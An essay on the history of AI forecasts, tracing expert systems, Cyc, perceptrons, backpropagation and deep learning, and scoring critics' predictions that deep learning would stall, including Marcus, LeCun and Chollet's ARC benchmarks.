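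In 1981 Japan's government announced a more ambitious effort, the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its planners hoped for machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The United States responded with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. No machine could do these things well by 1991, and Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the end of the project's original goals to the 1990s. The project was therefore a failed forecast of what machines would be able to do by a set date. It is weaker evidence about expert systems, because much of the effort went into chips and other hardware.

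Muehlhauser looked for similar ambition elsewhere in the early 1980s and found little. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, only three predictions of human-level AI or something like it were made between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolations from the growth of computing power, and none had much to do with expert systems. He admits that the collection is patchy, so the shortage of predictions from those years is weak evidence on its own.

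The business press also reported doubts. A 1982 article in Fortune opened by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It warned readers about the "first-step fallacy", which Dreyfus had accused AI researchers of committing in 1972. In 1984 the magazine reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that significant advances would need new breakthroughs. This stall claim, made by researchers inside the field, was right.

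Companies mostly heard about expert systems as better software. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983), a report for British businesses, described programs that "go through a rudimentary form of reasoning" to suggest possible solutions. Four years later, the Butler Cox Foundation (1987) told managers to act at once on the "threats and opportunities", a more excited message but still one about business. Some customers believed more than this. In a survey of British companies for the government's Alvey programme, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the systems in use were fairly simple and that misconceptions were widespread among executives.

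### The warning of an AI winter

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which, five years later, the US military's Strategic Computing programme had collapsed when its self-driving vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up had also failed, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter".

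This was a warning and not a prediction. He told the audience that he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". The other speakers disagreed about how much trouble was coming:

- Ron Ohlander, of the Defense Department's research agency, expected a shakeout among expert system companies fairly soon, but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.
- Schank expected big companies to staff their AI groups with people who knew little about AI, get poor results, and complain to senior officials. He described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems, thinking that they already contained everything a person knows.
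- John McDermott, R1's author, thought customers were cautious, and that those who were disappointed would become better informed and carry on.

An audience member then asked for successful systems other than R1. John McDermott named several, but he could not say how much those outside DEC were used or how much money they saved.

The panel shows that senior researchers were uneasy and that some expected a commercial setback, but not that they foresaw the winter. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" at most. He also thought it was a mistake to believe that "more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or a faster machine, would be enough. That belief comes close to a sufficiency claim, but he did not say who held it.

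An AI winter still followed the boom. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many American expert systems ran, collapsed in 1987. The market for expert systems was predicted to reach $4 billion, but it reached only about a tenth of that. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, calls this the real AI winter and denies that there was one in the 1970s.

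The programs did somewhat better than the market. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that most business systems in Britain ran on ordinary personal computers, so the crash in special hardware mattered less there. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, nearly all in papers from 1986 or later. But people seldom publish papers about programs they have abandoned, and a system in use one year may be gone the next. Only about a third of an important group of commercial systems listed in 1987 were still thriving in 1992.

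### Cyc

Unlike most of the industry, Douglas Lenat bet that symbolic AI would be enough. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that everyone has, such as that people cannot be in two places at once. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project at MCC to write this knowledge down as explicit facts and rules. He expected his team to enter it by hand for about ten years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

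In 1968, Minsky estimated that great intelligence would need about a million facts. By 2017, Cyc had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, according to IEEE Spectrum, yet in 2021 the magazine judged it "still nowhere near achieving general intelligence". Cyc found some paying customers, but it never moved from hand-entered rules to learning mostly by reading.

Lenat did not think Cyc had failed. In 2023, the year he died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for combining Cyc with language models because their strengths were complementary. Language models were fluent and covered far more subjects, while Cyc could reason through long chains of steps and show its work. Combining them would keep symbolic reasoning as a component, but it would mean giving up the idea that hand-entered knowledge would be enough.

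Cyc also comes closest to testing whether programmers could supply the missing knowledge, a point on which Papert and Dreyfus disagreed. The result favours Dreyfus on knowledge written by hand, though one project cannot show that different rules, or ten times as many, would also have fallen short. It does not support his wider doubts about computers, since language models later learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text.

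### What kind of failure it was

The expert systems boom was mainly a case of commercial overconfidence. Investors and some executives expected more from the products than they got, but few people had claimed that adding rules would lead to human-level AI. The Cyc project did make that claim, but it missed its own deadline and has shown no sign of succeeding since. The market crash is better known than Cyc's failure, but it is weaker evidence of whether the method was sufficient.

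Commercial success and failure are both poor guides to how far an AI method can go. R1 saved DEC millions of dollars a year, but it was no closer to general intelligence with 6,000 rules than with 250. A market can also collapse because of prices or maintenance costs, even if the method could have gone further. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares this boom with the current one in language models and points out that busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment. A method can therefore lose its researchers before anyone has found its limits.

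Anyone counting failures should also avoid counting the same one twice. Expert systems were a form of symbolic AI, and their rules came from earlier work in that tradition. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits Newell with introducing this kind of rule to AI as a way of modelling human thought, and says that Feigenbaum adopted it after talking with Newell in the 1960s. If early translation programs and Cyc both fell short because people cannot write down enough of what they know, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

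## How did neural networks go from dismissed to dominant, and what did they keep from older methods?

A list of AI's failed methods written in 1970 or 2005 would probably have included neural networks. Most groups working on them gave up in the 1960s. The method came back in 1986, lost favour again in the 1990s, and has led the field since 2012. Its critics were often right about the networks of their own day, so it is the most awkward case for inferring a method's limits from its record.

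### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The perceptron was a machine for learning to tell shapes apart. Its light sensors formed a "retina", and each was wired at random to some of a second group, the association units. These fed a response unit, which multiplied each incoming signal by the strength of its connection (its weight), added up the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. In the standard version, training changed only these weights. After a wrong answer, the procedure adjusted them slightly toward the right one. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the machine, showed that if any setting of these weights could do a task, the procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

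In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a forthcoming machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". His evidence was mostly calculation. He predicted that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two answers, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 percent of the time about a shape it had seen and 85 percent of the time about a new one. Simulations on an IBM computer agreed with the main predictions. But he also reported that, without a trainer, this version ended up giving the same answer to everything.

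Rosenblatt and the newspapers made claims for the machine that were about as inflated as Simon's. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July 1958, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. In another Times article from that year, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, Rosenblatt said the machine would be "the first device to think as the human brain". In 1959 he wrote that it could have original ideas.

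Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work. Olazaran (1991) found in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that Rosenblatt openly listed the machine's faults. The perceptron measured similarity by overlap, so a square on the left of the retina counted as entirely different from the same square on the right. It could not reliably separate a figure from its background or recognise a relation such as one object being inside another. In 1962 Rosenblatt called these last two problems "the most baffling impediments" to progress. He also had no efficient way to train more than the final layer of weights.

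### What Minsky and Papert proved

The simplest task that defeats a single layer is exclusive-or, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit gives the inputs weights a and b and switches on when the total is greater than a threshold t. The four cases require:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on: a > t
- only the second on: b > t
- both on: a + b ≤ t

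Adding the middle two lines gives a + b > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t. So a + b > t, which contradicts the last line and means that no weights can work, however long the training lasts.

Adding a unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output. The output also receives 1 from each active input, and its threshold is 0.5.

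| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Off | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | Off | 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | Off | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | On | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | No |

Researchers knew well before 1969 that single-layer networks cannot compute exclusive-or. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used it to illustrate the limits of these networks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved something more general in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A real perceptron has association units, and a single unit wired to both inputs can compute exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the retina, the perceptron's input grid, an association unit must be connected to for the machine to do a given task.

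Parity, which is deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even, requires at least one association unit connected to every point. Rosenblatt's Mark I had 400 points and allowed each unit at most 40 connections, so no amount of training could have taught it parity over the whole retina. Connectedness, which is deciding whether the lit points form a single object, also requires units connected to more and more points as the retina grows. A machine with such units is possible, but it loses the design's main attraction, which was reaching a global answer by adding up many small local observations.

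Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program, working one step at a time, does both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people are bad at them too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Block's reply is a good one if the aim is to imitate human vision, but not if the aim is to build a machine that can do whatever people can, because people can also count the dots.

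### The conjecture, and the money

The theorems covered networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only a few remarks about networks with more. They saw "no reason to suppose" that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and they invited others to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem and labelled their judgement a guess, which turned out to be wrong.

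Many readers did not distinguish between the two. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, complained that the field had taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad, although more than half of it was about things perceptrons could do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the book had invited this reading. Its mathematical analysis left out Rosenblatt's chapters on machines with several layers, including one that described a learning procedure that sent errors backwards through the network.

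Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". The dates don't fit this claim very well. Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that his group at Stanford had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with several layers. By about 1966 the group was moving to adaptive antennas. At about the same time, the Stanford Research Institute's neural network group ran short of money and ideas and turned to building the robot Shakey. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining funding. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, before the revival of neural networks.

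The book's arguments circulated before it was published. Minsky had criticised perceptrons in print in 1961, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus say drafts of the book were circulating from about 1965. The Dreyfuses treat the attack as the immediate cause of the collapse, and add that it succeeded because AI researchers already shared a philosophical preference for explicit symbols. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and said he and Minsky had wanted to stop funding going to misguided applications.

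Olazaran goes further and attributes the official verdict against neural networks to symbolic AI's rise to power. He is right that the theorems gave nobody a logical reason to abandon networks with several layers, but Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had a technical reason, because they could not train them. *Perceptrons* probably did more to delay a recovery than to cause the collapse. Its conjecture that adding layers would not help contributed more to that delay than its theorems did, because researchers already knew that a single layer was weak and hoped that more layers would overcome its limits.

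### Backpropagation

Training several layers is hard because nobody knows what the hidden units should do. If the output is wrong, any of the weights that led to it could be at fault. The on/off units of the 1960s made this worse because a small change to a weight usually left the output unchanged, so it didn't show which way to adjust the weight.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used units whose output changes smoothly. Their procedure, backpropagation, has four steps:

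1. Run an example through the network and record what every unit does.
2. Compare the output with the right answer.
3. Work backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeat with more examples.

A chain of two weights shows how the third step works. An input of 1 is multiplied by 2 and then by 3, so the output is 6, and the right answer is 5. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by twice as much. A small increase in the first weight raises it by three times as much, because the second weight magnifies the effect. The output is too high, so both weights should come down, and the first should come down further. Cutting the first by 0.15 and the second by 0.10 gives

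1.85 × 2.90 = 5.365,

and the error falls from 1 to 0.365. The same bookkeeping works for billions of weights, and it costs only a few times as much computation as running the network forwards.

As the weights change, the hidden units come to represent useful features of the task that no programmer has specified, which Rosenblatt's training procedure could not achieve. Paul Werbos had already described backpropagation in a 1974 thesis, but it caught on in 1986.

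Not everyone thought the new networks were the future. In one experiment from the same period, a small network took 2,232 training cycles to learn exclusive-or, an average of 558 for each of the four possible inputs. Papert remarked that believers could take this as a sign of life and sceptics could say "But barely." In 1988 he still thought people were seriously exaggerating the power of the new networks, which was a reasonable opinion given this result.

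### The second decline and AlexNet

Backpropagation soon had practical uses. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, believes this was the first real-world application of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation. American banks later used similar networks to process cheques. Progress then stalled, and by 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines and other methods with more elegant mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

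The main trouble was that networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, were very hard to train. Many researchers concluded that learning in such a network from random starting weights was too difficult. Most computer vision specialists thought people had to design vision systems by hand. Around 2012 their leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design one.

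The 2012 ImageNet photo-classification contest changed researchers' minds about neural networks. An entry made an error when the right category was not among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 15.3 percent for their entry, AlexNet, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They reached that rate by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 18.2 percent, which would still have won easily. Within a year or two, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

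### Data, processors or ideas?

AlexNet was recognisably the same kind of program as LeCun's digit reader, but much larger. Both were convolutional networks trained with backpropagation. Convolutional networks apply the same small feature detectors all over an image, which largely deals with Rosenblatt's problem of the two squares, since a detector that works on the left also works on the right.

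| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Numbers describing each image | 256 | 150,528 |
| Units | About 1,000 | 650,000 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that AlexNet had almost 100,000 times as much raw data to learn from.

Neither the data nor the machines to process it existed in 1986. The photographs in ImageNet came from the web, and Fei-Fei Li's team hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. The team was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, which Nvidia and others had developed for video games.

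AlexNet also used new ideas. Its units passed on a positive total unchanged and turned a negative one into zero. In a test, a smaller network trained six times as fast with these units as with the older S-shaped response. At the slower rate, AlexNet's five or six days of training would have taken a month or more. Another technique, dropout, switched off a random half of the units in two layers for each training example, so that units could not rely on particular other units. Without dropout, the network tended to memorise its training pictures.

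In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the success of deep networks mainly to resources. They wrote that the networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and they called Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient. That seems right, but the data was decisive only for a method that could use it. The other teams in 2012 had the same photographs and could have bought the same chips, and the best of them made over 70 percent more errors.

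The gap before 1986 was different because the missing piece was largely an idea. Even so, backpropagation might not have helped Rosenblatt much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, said that "he lived in the wrong period" and that the means of building what he wanted did not exist. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that large networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon, whereas ordinary computers could reuse a small processor.

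### What survived from the older methods

Backpropagation is the clearest example of an older method still in use. Developers still train language models by calculating how each weight affects the error and adjusting all the weights a little, as Rumelhart and his colleagues did, though with better rules for the size of each step. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff wrote an even older learning rule, for single-layer networks, in 1959. Engineers kept using it in modems and telephone echo cancellers when neural networks first fell out of fashion.

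AlphaGo kept search, symbolic AI's main technique. The program played out many possible continuations from the current position. In each one it followed moves that one of its neural networks recommended or that had done well so far, until it reached a position it had not examined. It estimated who was winning there and used that estimate to update its rating of every move along the way. It then played the move it had explored most. This is heuristic search in Newell and Simon's sense, except that the heuristics come from training. Search also made the program much stronger. DeepMind rated a 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185 points with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning.

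Proof checkers are purely symbolic programs. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, the logician Avigad (2025) gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof proposes proof steps, the checker Lean accepts or rejects them, and the network learns from the results. The symbolic program therefore helps train the network as well as check its proofs. Such help is useful but not always necessary. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose.

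Language models also write and run ordinary computer code. A model asked whether a string of 10,000 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones may well get it wrong if it answers directly, but it can write a short program that counts them. Minsky and Papert said in 1969 that this task, called parity, was easy for a serial program and hard for a perceptron, and a model that runs code can use the serial program.

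The parts of symbolic AI that survived mostly search, calculate or check exactly. Handwritten knowledge has fared much worse. Learned features replaced the edge and corner detectors that vision researchers had designed, and language models replaced handwritten grammars. Avigad notes that Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, doesn't use the word "logic" on its web pages about its history in AI.

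### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained many language models to reason at length before they answer. They do this with reinforcement learning, usually after the older training in predicting text. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a coding task. If the answer is right, training makes the steps that led to it more likely.

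This is arguably a new paradigm. A model trained only to predict text learns to imitate what people have written, while one rewarded for correct answers can discover methods that nobody wrote down. It also produces much of its own training material, so a shortage of human text matters less. Developers can also improve its answers by letting it run longer on each question, without making the network larger.

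However, almost every component is old. The network is usually still a transformer, it starts from weights learned by predicting text, and backpropagation still adjusts them. Samuel's checkers program learned from its own play in the 1950s, and AlphaGo combined deep networks with reinforcement learning eight years before o1. The basic assumption is still that intelligence comes from adjusting connection strengths in response to experience.

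The second case is stronger because shared assumptions hold a paradigm together, so reasoning models are a major development within deep learning. They are still a real departure from the narrower method of scaling up text prediction. Their success therefore contradicts anyone who said in 2022 that deep learning would not produce strong mathematicians, but not someone who said this only of text prediction alone.

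### When the inputs are missing

For more than twenty years after 1986, neural networks looked inadequate for recognising ordinary photographs, largely because nobody had enough labelled pictures or fast enough chips. A critic who tested every existing network in 1995 could still have reached the wrong conclusion about the method.

However, supporters of any failed method can make the same excuse. Somebody could say that Cyc only needs ten times as many rules. The excuse deserves more credit when supporters can name the missing input and show that adding some of it already helps. Krizhevsky and his colleagues could do this by 2012, when their results improved as they made the network larger and trained it for longer. The builders of R1, by contrast, found that each new rule made the program harder to maintain. But in the 1990s, nobody could show such a trend for very deep networks, because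 nobody could train them well enough.

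## How have predictions that deep learning would stall turned out?

Neural networks have kept improving since 2012, and critics have predicted throughout that the improvement would stop short of something important. Scoring such a prediction requires its date, its wording, a test anyone could observe, the outcome, and, if a system passed, how long that took. A prediction without a test can't be scored, and a remark that systems fail at something today doesn't count as a prediction that they always will.

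### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, then at New York University, wrote in The New Yorker in November 2012 that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". Dreyfus had made the same point with a man climbing a tree. It is a fair warning against the first-step fallacy, but the word "necessarily" means that no result could prove it wrong. Marcus was more definite elsewhere in the article, where he wrote that networks were likely to have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling" and that he saw no obvious way for them to make logical inferences. GPT-4 could handle both in 2023.

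In January 2018 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which lists ten limits. He wrote that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new tasks, had no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure such as nested clauses, and struggled with open-ended inference. He also wrote that it was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, could not inherently tell causation from correlation, assumed a stable world, gave answers that people could not fully trust, and was hard to engineer with. He qualified most of these with "thus far", so they were more descriptions than forecasts.

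Four of the ten problems have mostly gone. Language models can take on a new task from a short description, follow nested clauses, draw conclusions that a text doesn't state, and use a great deal of background knowledge. Four others remain. Models need enormous amounts of training data, nobody can fully explain how they reach an answer, their answers are sometimes wrong without warning, and engineers cannot fix one fault without risking others. The last two problems, understanding causation and coping with a changing world, are harder to judge. Models reason well about causes described to them, and they can look up recent events, but what they learned in training stops at a certain date.

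In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus went further and suggested that deep learning might already be approaching a point of diminishing returns. He cited recent work on models larger than GPT-3, in which extra size had started to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described tests of GPT-3 that he had run with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one, a thirsty person with a cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

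GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's essay and was much better at reasoning and common sense, so progress had not stalled where he thought it might. He had written "may", and developers had improved the model with human feedback as well as size, but the essay's title was still wrong. The essay was more accurate about trustworthiness. Marcus cited a Google paper in which larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy, and models in 2026 still state falsehoods fluently, if less often.

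A few months after the essay, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that gives the critics a proper test. He named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
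- convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

In 2022, Gary Marcus offered to bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The last task, converting mathematical proofs from natural language into symbolic form, already looks within reach, given the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI looks least likely to manage working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. This is a much better prediction than his 2012 remark that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, because everyone will know in three years whether it was right.

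### Yann LeCun

LeCun's criticism is of language models, and he gave an example of their limits on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed no text explains this, so a machine that learned only from text would never know it, even a "GPT-5000".

OpenAI's models were answering questions like this correctly within about a year. LeCun may well have been right that hardly anybody writes the fact down. But people write a great deal about trays, carts and ships that makes sense only if things move with whatever carries them, and that was apparently enough for the models to learn it. He could reply that producing the right sentence is not the same as having a toddler's grasp of moving objects, which may be true, but he had said that the machine would never learn the fact.

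LeCun's case for world models doesn't depend on the table. A world model takes in a description of a scene and a possible action, and predicts the description of the scene that would follow. A machine with a good world model can predict the results of several actions and choose the one whose result is closest to its goal. LeCun wants the model to learn mostly from video and to predict only the features that matter, since nobody can predict every leaf on a tree. Dina reports that he raised about $1 billion to build this at AMI. On a podcast in March 2025, he said there was "absolutely no way" that scaling up language models would lead to human-level AI. According to Dina, he said in a talk in Paris in July 2026 that they were useful, but not a route to real intelligence.

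That claim has no deadline and is still unresolved. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, which suggests testing whether a language model can learn an unfamiliar physical skill from a similar amount of experience. This is a better test than the table example because a model can't pass it by describing the answer.

### François Chollet and the ARC tasks

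François Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep learning library Keras, thought AI researchers were wrong to measure skill at a task, because a system can become very good at one by practising on millions of examples. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and in 2019 he published a set of puzzles for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grid might contain several hollow blue shapes, and the second might fill in the largest one with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Guessing is hopeless because the largest grids, with 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours, can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways. The test is also meant to prevent memorising, since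 every task has a different rule and the scoring uses tasks that developers have not seen. The rules need only ideas that small children have, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 3% (spring 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
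| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% in another (December 2026) |

The first winner, in 2020, was a symbolic program. It solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Programs of that type led for the next three years. GPT-4o, used on its own, scored only about 5 percent in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during that year's contest, mainly through test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on the examples in each new task before it answers. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computation.

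Chollet took this seriously. He said in a remark on Simon Willison's weblog in January 2025 that passing the test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but "rather little" about how close a system was to a human. The second version had harder puzzles, which take a person about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. OpenAI's public release of o3 scored under 3 percent on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest winner scored 24 percent at 20 cents a task. A month later, the company Poetiq reached 75 percent on the public tasks by adding its own software to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In the results announced on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85 percent on the hidden tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent (Faisal,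 *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible moves, and gets no instructions, so it has to work out even the aim of the game by trying moves and seeing what happens. The score depends on how many moves it takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time, so a program that solves a level only after many wasted moves scores low. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. People can solve all the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models' scores rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 7.78 percent in July.

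Part of the trouble was the software between the game and the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it got too long. With these settings, the same model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against what they had seen, and plan with it. That brought the score on the public games to about 99 percent without changing the models' weights, although the researchers used a stronger model to rerun any game that went badly and kept the better result.

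On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on games outside the public set in the standard setup, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Faisal reports that by December its successor had reached 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent with its reasoning kept, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2 percent. The standard setup is the fairer way to compare companies, but the scores with reasoning kept seem more relevant to what a trained network can do, because a model that remembers its own thinking is given no extra information about the game.

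Chollet's own claims have a mixed record. In June 2024 he called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. Six months later o3 passed the test he had designed, though its long reasoning may make it something other than a language model. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) made the more careful claim that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The claim still stood in March 2026, when models with no reasoning stage did poorly even on the test's original puzzles.

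When ARC-AGI-3 came out that month, he said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models were lost in an unfamiliar game because they had a "very low ability to recombine" what they knew. "It's the way the entire paradigm works," he said. A little over five months later, Astra did what this diagnosis had made sound so difficult.

Chollet's forecast was better than his diagnosis. Replies to a Hacker News comment by the user intenex quote him as having expected a leading model to master the games "in about a year", depending on how hard companies tried. They also quote him as saying after Astra that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He can fairly repeat a point he made in March, before Astra, that even a near-perfect score would not be human level, since a game takes minutes to learn and people go on learning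 for decades.

### The critics' scores

| Date and critic | Claim | Observable test | Outcome by December 2026 | Time until overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Marcus | A better ladder doesn't necessarily reach the moon | None | No score | |
| 2012, Marcus | Networks will probably have trouble with abstract ideas and have no obvious route to logical inference | Questions about family relations and simple logic | Overtaken | About 10 years |
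| 2018, Marcus | Ten limits of deep learning "thus far" | Varies | Four mostly overtaken, four still hold, two unclear | About 2 to 5 years for the four |
| 2018, Marcus | Deep learning needs other techniques to reach AGI | Human-level AI from deep learning alone | Open, and depends on what counts as another technique | |
| January 2022, LeCun | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with its table | Asking it | Overtaken | About 1 year |
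| March 2022, Marcus | Scaling may be near diminishing returns | Whether the next models reason better | Overtaken | 1 year |
| June 2024, Chollet | Language models are an off-ramp | ARC-AGI-1 | Overtaken, if o3 counts as a language model | 6 months |
| 2025, Chollet | Pretraining has plateaued on generalisation | ARC-AGI-1, without a reasoning stage | Held in March 2026 | |
| March 2026, Chollet | The paradigm recombines knowledge badly in unfamiliar situations | ARC-AGI-3 | Overtaken on these games | 5 months |
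| 2022, Marcus | AI will fail at least three of five tasks in 2029 | The tasks | Open | |
| 2026, LeCun | Language models will not lead to real intelligence | None agreed | Open | |

The table can't give a general rate of error because it covers only three people, and because journalists and opponents repeat a critic's worst predictions more often than the sensible ones. The times also shrink partly because of the skills each critic chose. A critic who names a skill just beyond the latest model will see AI achieve it sooner than one who names competent cooking.

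### Radiologists and driverless cars

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". Nautilus quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. By 2021 networks could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as looking for breast cancer in mammograms, but no system could do a radiologist's whole job. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that no radiologist had lost a job to a machine. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In 2026 hospitals use many programs that read scans, and they still train and hire radiologists.

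Promises about cars have a similar history.

| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, Sergey Brin of Google | Ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | Late. Public rides with nobody at the wheel began around Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016, Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Wrong |
| 2016, Elon Musk | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Wrong |
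| 2019, Musk | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong |
| 2021, Sam Altman of OpenAI | Within five years, programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice | Right about the documents and the advice |

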